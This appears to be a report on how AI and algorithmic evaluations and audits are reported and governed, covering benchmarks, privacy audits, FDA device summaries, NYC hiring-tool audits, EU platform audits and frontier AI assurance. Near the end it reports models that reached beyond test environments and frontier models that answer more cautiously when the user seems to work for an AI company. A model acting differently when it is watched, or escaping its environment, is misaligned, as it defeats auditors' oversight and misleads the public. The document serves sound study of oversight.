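In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. To choose the papers, they searched 46,114 by keyword, used a language model to narrow the results to 522, and had 29 experts select and code the final 445.

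If the 445 papers were a random sample from a larger population, the Wilson interval around this figure would run from about 13% to 20%. Coding errors may matter more than sampling error. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.524. For a yes-or-no question, that score would mean they gave the same answer for about 76% of papers. The average covers 30 questions, some of which need much more judgement than whether a paper contains a statistical test. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review.

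### Audits of privacy guarantees

Intervals are much more common in research on auditing differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a program's output. The limit is usually written ε, and a lower value means stronger privacy. A typical auditor runs the program many times, with and without a particular record, and tries to tell from the output which runs included it.

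Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 papers for *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*. They found the papers through a database search in January 2025 and by following citations. Going by the works they cite for each method, 23 papers used exact Clopper-Pearson intervals and six gave no interval. Most of the rest used other kinds of interval or methods of their own.

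Privacy auditors have a practical reason to report intervals. They usually aim to show that a program leaks more than its developer claims, and a few lucky guesses could make a sound program look faulty.

### Audit cards and model reports

Readers also need to know who carried out an evaluation and under what conditions. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard form for this information, based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. An audit card covers six features of an evaluation, along with the evaluators' assumptions, the limitations of their work and the reasons for their choices.

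They scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside bodies. Each feature received 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a thorough account. They also checked whether 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies, required or recommended reporting each feature. For each feature, the table counts the reports that scored at least 1 and the frameworks that required or recommended reporting it.

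| Feature | Examples of what to report | Reports (of 20) | Frameworks (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Auditors' expertise and background | 12 | 11 |
| What | Scope, goal, when the result will be out of date | 20 | 15 |
| How | Test procedure and meaning of the scores | 20 | 13 |
| Access | Level of access to the model, time, computing power | 7 | 2 |
| Integrity | How auditors were chosen and paid | 3 | 8 |
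| Review | Independent checks, contact for corrections | 18 | 16 |

The two least reported features, access and integrity, are the ones a reader needs to judge an auditor's independence. Even the three reports that scored on integrity mostly described contracts with the people who provided human comparison scores, not with the auditors. No report explained what would make its findings outdated, such as further training of the model.

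The scores measure disclosure rather than quality, so a report that openly stated and justified its lack of any review would receive full marks for that feature. Staufer and colleagues leave statistical details to guidance on each type of test, so they did not count confidence intervals. One such guide is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its minimum requirement includes a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval or standard error, and full credit also requires the number of test runs.

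*Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a monitoring tool that automates part of this checking. The tool covers 101,843 results from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, and the paper reports systematic gaps in what evaluators disclose. The results cover less than 3% of possible model-benchmark pairs, so a buyer comparing two models can't count on finding scores for both on the same test.

### Regulators' files on medical AI

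When the FDA clears a medical device, it publishes a summary of the evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the summaries of 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023. Six researchers extracted the data using a shared codebook. The summaries omitted the sample size for 53.3% of devices, and reported sensitivity for only 24.0% and specificity for only 22.0%. The review did not count how many summaries reported confidence intervals, but a reader can't calculate one without the sample size.

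Reporting was still poor for devices authorised in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covered 168 of them and found complete sensitivity and specificity figures for fewer than a fifth.

Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, searched 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 for keywords, and seven researchers then judged whether each match was real evidence or only a passing mention. They reported evidence of robustness in 57.6% of summaries. However, this category combines uncertainty estimates with stress tests, repeatability and the handling of missing data, so the figure doesn't show how many summaries included an interval.

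The percentage is also based on only 519 of the 1,105 summaries, because the team excluded the 586 that contained no relevant evidence. As a share of all 1,105, the figure for robustness is about 27%. The team reported that 24.7% of the 519 had no evidence for any of its six principles, but including the excluded summaries raises this to about 65%.

Among the 519, the share with evidence on fairness, such as results for subgroups, rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025. The share with evidence on usability, which includes how clinicians work with the device, fell from 36.2% to 16.2%.

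Better accuracy figures would not show whether patients benefit. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for registered trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 devices to trials, but only three of these trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or serious illness, as their main result.

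### Unreported work and untested claims

A survey of published reports can't establish whether unreported work was done. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) states that the FDA requires companies to submit confidence intervals with their performance estimates, while Christodoulou and colleagues describe this as a recommendation. In either case, the agency may hold intervals that its public summaries omit. Salih and colleagues acknowledge that a gap may mean the evidence doesn't exist or wasn't disclosed, and Abulibdeh and colleagues note that the FDA also has monitoring methods that aren't public.

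An auditor with access to the company's documents can ask for the missing figure, but a researcher with just the public summary can conclude only that outsiders cannot check the claim.

A performance claim can be true even if it is reported without an uncertainty interval. The surveys therefore measure how much readers have to take on trust, but do not estimate how often developers are wrong. Even the calculation of false claims in medical imaging relied on scores reported by the papers themselves.

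### The case against demanding intervals everywhere

Calculating an interval from existing results takes little work, but making it narrow enough to be useful can be expensive. Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that detecting a one-point gain in accuracy requires a test set at least eight times the median of 500 images, or about 4,000, and experts may have to label every image.

Privacy audits can require far more computation. If a faulty program gives away the tested record every time, an auditor will make no mistakes in 1,000 runs with the record and 1,000 without, but exact confidence intervals will still include error rates of up to about 0.37%. This proves only that ε is at least about 5.6. To disprove a claim that ε is 8, the auditor would need about 11,000 runs of each kind, and each run of a machine-learning audit can require retraining the model. Annamalai and colleagues describe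 methods that need only one run, but for complex training methods these still greatly underestimate the possible leakage.

A requirement to report intervals can also produce false precision. Four of the 23 privacy papers with exact intervals estimated a whole curve of possible error rates but gave an interval valid for only one point on it, and those intervals look as rigorous as the others.

The symbol "±" can also be ambiguous in medical imaging papers. Suppose a paper reports an average Dice score of 0.80 ± 0.08 on 62 images, the median test size for segmentation. If 0.08 is the standard deviation of scores across images, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about 0.78 to 0.82, but if it is the standard error, the interval is about 0.64 to 0.96. Among the segmentation papers that reported a standard deviation, 61.7% did not explain how they had calculated it.

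The most serious objection is that intervals cover only sampling error, which may be the smallest problem. Bean and colleagues found that 27.0% of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, the use of whatever data was easy to obtain. For example, a benchmark might take its questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model could do well on these questions and fail with larger numbers.

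These are good arguments against requiring every evaluator to produce a narrow interval, but they don't justify leaving out the counts. An evaluator who already has the results can publish the number of cases, the number of errors of each kind and any grouping of the cases with almost no extra work. Readers can then calculate an interval themselves or decide that some other source of error matters more.

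## Audits in practice: hiring tools, public agencies, platforms and frontier AI

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated employment decision tools, such as software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The summary must include the number of applicants, which evaluators often leave out, along with the selection or scoring rate and the impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two.

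### The impact ratio

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 12 of 40 women (30%) and 40 of 100 men (40%), the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. American employment lawyers compare such ratios with the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and, according to the department's guide, does not require an employer to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

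The ratio ignores sample size, as these invented results show. The p-values come from an ordinary test for a difference between two proportions.

| Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 40 | 40 of 100 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 13 of 40 | 40 of 100 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 4,100 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 10,000 | 0.82 | Below 0.001 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 980 of 1,000 | 0.92 | Below 0.001 |

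The first tool's ratio is below 0.8, but chance could easily explain the gap. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.44 to 1.28, and selecting one more woman would have raised it above the threshold. Even if a tool's true selection rate were 40% for both sexes, the women's ratio would fall below 0.8 in about 18% of samples this size. The third tool meets the threshold, although its gap is almost certainly not due to chance. The fourth has a higher ratio still, but it rejects 10% of women and 2% of men. The ratio does not show this fivefold difference because it is based only on selection rates.

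A good ratio is also no evidence that the tool picks suitable people. With enough applicants, a program that chose by tossing a coin would have a ratio close to 1 for every group.

The department lets the auditor leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, a rule that *Null Compliance*, a study discussed below, attributes to concern about small samples. But a percentage is a poor measure of whether a sample is too small. The auditor may omit a group of 199 from a pool of 10,000 applicants, even though 199 is enough for a rough estimate, yet must report on a group of three in a pool of 100.

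Employers may also rely on pooled data from several companies that use the same tool, even if those companies hire for different kinds of jobs. Suppose the tool selects 10 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men at one employer, a ratio of 0.5, and 450 of 900 women and 450 of 900 men at a larger one. The first employer may post the pooled ratio of 0.98.

Of the five components, a Local Law 144 audit covers only subgroup results, which bear on representativeness. Repeating the audit each year might reveal a large drift in those results. The law does not require confidence intervals, tests of edge cases or any check on the recruiters who use the scores. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

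### 391 employers and 18 audit reports

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They posed as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tool. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report.

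Those figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law, because it covers an employer only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the department's rules, that means, for example, that the software's score carries more weight than any other factor. Two companies with the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. When the researchers wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt.

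The published reports were favourable, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a financial incentive to withhold poor results. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which the researchers put at no more than $547,500 a year, whereas a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. One employer had posted a report with ratios below 0.8 but removed it before the study began, for reasons not known outside the company.

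Selective publication could produce this pattern. If 50 of 100 tools had low ratios, and employers published one of those results and 20 of the other 50, one of the 21 published ratios would be low. The study can't prove that this happened, but it does show that the published ratios can't be treated as a fair sample of hiring tools in New York.

Even the published audits had gaps. The audit firm Holistic AI reported no impact ratios by race or ethnicity for a tool used by the property company Lendlease. Across all the reports, employers omitted 20% of ratios under the 2% rule, most of them for indigenous groups. None of the reports explained its figures well enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply.

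Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also identified problems with the law's data requirements, coverage of demographic groups and use of impact ratios. They work for Eticas, which developed a tool to help employers comply, so they have both a commercial interest in the law and direct experience of it.

### When the state audited the enforcers

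In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit found the system "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The city relied on complaints, but when state auditors called its 311 information line with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the right department.

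The state's auditors also reviewed 32 companies. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that they found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city had found one. Employers may decide much for themselves, so these instances may not be violations. The review still shows the value of redoing a sample of someone else's checks, since the city's own records showed almost no problems. The city has since promised improvements, according to the title of DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

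### Government algorithms

The comptroller has also examined the government's own use of AI. In an audit that City & State (2026) reported on in August, the comptroller faulted New York City for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesman replied that the latest annual list, published in March, contained a record number of tools. That could mean that agencies are reporting more fully or using more AI, and a list compiled from self-reports can't show which. The comptroller had concluded in an earlier report that New York State lacked an effective AI governance framework for its agencies.

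These audits examine organisations. They can establish that nobody has a complete inventory, which matters because an auditor can't test a system that nobody knows about. They don't measure how any of the tools performs, so of the five components they cover only record-keeping.

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes an audit of the risk-profiling algorithm used by DUO, the Dutch agency that administers student grants. The auditors used an unsupervised bias detection tool, which looks for clusters of similar people whom an algorithm treats differently. The tool doesn't need labels such as ethnicity, so it suits an agency that may not hold such data. However, it doesn't identify the demographic groups within a cluster. If students who live close to their parents receive high risk scores, someone still has to find out who those students are and whether the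 agency had a good reason to treat them differently.

Like the audits in New York, the DUO audit examined subgroup results, but it searched for the groups instead of starting from a legal list. The auditors published their work partly because the law does not always require audit reports to be public, which makes it hard for the field to develop common methods.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

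Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a broader kind of independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, including assessing and reducing the risks its service creates, and gives an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

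Article 37 is much stricter than Local Law 144 about who may audit. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months after it. The same firm may not audit a platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. New York's rules exclude people who helped develop or use the tool, who work for the employer or vendor, or who have a financial interest in either, but they impose no waiting period and no limit on repeat audits by the same auditor.

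The European audit nevertheless checks compliance with legal duties rather than performance in the sense of the triage example, and Article 37 names none of the five components. A platform could in principle receive a positive opinion for properly assessing the risks of its recommendation algorithm while the algorithm still recommended harmful videos to some users. Readers who want to know how the algorithm behaves need to examine the tests the auditor ran, not just the opinion.

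### A framework tried on two real systems

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University have tried to connect evidence on process with evidence on performance. They call their method "assurance" and reserve "audit" for a check of results after release, usually with a punitive purpose. In this report's terms, their method is a third-party audit of both the organisation and the system, intended to help the developer improve.

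The method has four parts. A responsibility matrix sets out who should do what at each stage, from the decision to build a system to monitoring it in use. An interview protocol gives the assessor questions for each of those people, including the system's users and those it affects. A maturity matrix describes good practice at every stage, so that the assessor can grade the process and its results. A report template prompts the assessor for recommendations.

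The researchers applied the method to a large company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, then interviewed six experts. They concluded that the method was usable in both organisations and found problems specific to each system. Of the five components, the method focuses most on data, monitoring and the people around the system, since the assessor examines data, models and experimental results and conducts interviews.

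This is early evidence. The researchers ran the pilots themselves, so the results do not show how well an auditor new to the method would do. They also did not compare the method with an ordinary audit of the same two systems, which might have found the same problems. They acknowledge they have not shown that a better process causes better results. A stronger trial would give several outside teams the same system with known faults and count how many faults each team found.

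### Four assurance levels for frontier AI

Audits of hiring or housing software cover one tool at a time, but companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, run many models at once and change them constantly. For these companies, Brundage and colleagues proposed the four assurance levels introduced earlier, which differ in how much access auditors have, how long the audit lasts and what auditors could miss.

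| Level | Can detect | Can miss | Independence | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | Disclosure of conflicts of interest | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Careless practice; selective reporting of good test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Waiting periods between jobs; several sources of income | $1 million or more |
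| 3, high | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring equipment | Someone other than the audited company pays | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Government probably takes part | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, the auditor might conclude that a three-week test found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Suppose the test consisted of 300 independent attempts, all unsuccessful. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a criminal who made 10,000 attempts would succeed about 100 times on average. The criminal may also be better than the auditor at writing requests. Brundage and colleagues accept that some professions would not call such a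 brief check an audit, but they consider it better than self-assessment alone.

Level 2 adds two checks that address weaknesses found in New York and elsewhere. The auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests, which makes it harder for the company to publish only favourable results. The auditor also confirms that the tested model is the one customers are using, since filters and settings can change after a test.

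Under the proposal, every finding is temporary and would lapse when one of its stated assumptions stopped being true. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, look again after a new release or a serious incident, and use software to watch for changes in between. This is the most developed treatment of drift in any of the audits described here, though most of it has not yet been put into practice. The methods for the first two levels also include a form of edge-case testing, in which auditors act as attackers, but they don't specify a number of test cases or a confidence interval.

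Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of that year. They suggested 2027 at the earliest for levels 3 and 4, provided investment began soon.

### American commitments and deadlines

An Illinois law signed in July 2026, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), described it as the first state law to require such audits.

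The federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
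- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports

The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it morally binding. It followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models had reached beyond their test environments, which the controls are partly meant to prevent.

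In December the companies agreed that each would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, adds that the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the January date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

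The order of these dates is awkward because a company can hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor will check. The company also writes those standards itself. An energetic auditor could use the month to object to weak standards, but another could wait for them and then accurately report that the company meets them. Of the five components, the accord addresses only monitoring, and only in general terms.

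### Accreditation and the people who want it

The accord does not define who counts as an independent auditor. In *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, Desai (2026) argues that two companies could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and outside review of auditors' work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and Fortune discloses this. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another practising auditor, is explicit about the commercial interest in rules, which would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

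Desai is an interested party but could still be right. Her observation about the accord is easy to check, and New York, which neither approves auditors nor keeps a list of them, shows what can happen without entry requirements. But accreditation also raises prices and keeps out newcomers, which benefits firms that already have it. Desai herself warns against a process too expensive for small developers.

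Existing accreditation rules are not quite suited to this work. ISO/IEC 42006 covers bodies that certify management systems, and people who can review a company's procedures may not be able to elicit dangerous capabilities from a model. Desai recognises this and asks for both technical evaluators and assurance professionals. She also praises a joint service that combines an established type of security examination with certification to AIUC-1, the private standard for AI agents.

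Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors in several tiers and specialities. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies, could withdraw accreditation. Some contributors to the proposal have an interest in auditing because they work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI models, or for UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, which sell certification or insurance. Not all contributors endorse every recommendation.

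### Who pays the auditor

In almost all the schemes above, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a company can look for one known to be lenient. *Null Compliance* cites research on air pollution that found that both regulated firms and the third-party auditors meant to check them had reported false data.

Companies also pay their own auditors in financial auditing, subject to safeguards against conflicts of interest. To limit such conflicts, Article 37 of the Digital Services Act bans fees that depend on the audit's result and limits how long a platform can use the same auditor. Neither rule stops a platform from replacing an auditor whose first report was harsh. Brundage and colleagues would use standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping around for auditors. Their scheme requires outside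 payment only from level 3, so companies could keep paying their auditors as long as audits stay at the first two levels.

An industry levy would be a workable compromise. Each company would pay into a common fund and an independent body would assign the auditors, so no company could reward or punish its own auditor.

### Access, and models that recognise their examiners

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies. At Anthropic they would have about the same access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Krywko's Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* collected objections from people who know the work.

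Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argued that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. He also feared that auditors with a desk and a place at staff drinks would find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, a professor of law who also directs a consultancy, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Auditors who stay long enough to understand a company may lose their independence, so fixed terms and rotation seem better than keeping them out.

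The critics also disliked Anthropic's proposed right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material from published reports. Amodei ruled out removing a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but outsiders could not verify that unless someone independent saw the full text. Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards, and in some cases regulators, receive the unedited report. If a company refuses access without good reason, they suggest that the auditor draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors already may.

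Even auditors with full access can get misleading results. In August 2026 Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. If a model responds to auditors in the same way, their tests will make it look safer than it is for the public. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. Chiodo would sample a model's behaviour when it has no cue that it is being tested. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling ordinary use does not reveal new problems before they occur. Auditors need both sampling and deliberate tests, just as a laboratory needs both ordinary and edge cases.

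### Liability and audit-washing

Employers in New York risk being sued over the results they publish. A safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability for what an honest audit reveals, would encourage publication but could deprive rejected applicants of their best evidence. A narrower rule might protect a company only if it published the whole report and corrected the problem within a fixed period.

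Auditors may need protection from legal action when they probe a system in good faith, but if nobody can sue them for careless work, they have less reason to be careful. Brundage and colleagues therefore want safe harbours that cover only auditors who follow established good practice and that leave no gap in liability.

Critics use the term "audit-washing" for an audit that makes a system look trustworthy without seriously testing it. A company can do this without publishing anything false, by choosing a narrow scope, writing its own criteria, hiring a lenient auditor or withholding a bad report. In Desai's example, customers mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole system, although the report's scope leaves out the major risks.

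The charge is hard to prove against a particular company, because a narrow audit may be all that the law requires. One employer in the *Null Compliance* study posted a bias audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its tool. The employer could have been evading the law, or it could have been cautious and done more than it had to. Even weak audits make some information public. Before Local Law 144, outsiders had no impact ratios to criticise.

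To answer the charge that it hides unfavorable audits, a company can announce an audit before it starts, naming the auditor, the criteria and the publication date. If no report appears by that date, outsiders will know it is missing. New York's law doesn't require this announcement, so an employer there can commission an audit and read the result before deciding whether to disclose the audit at all.
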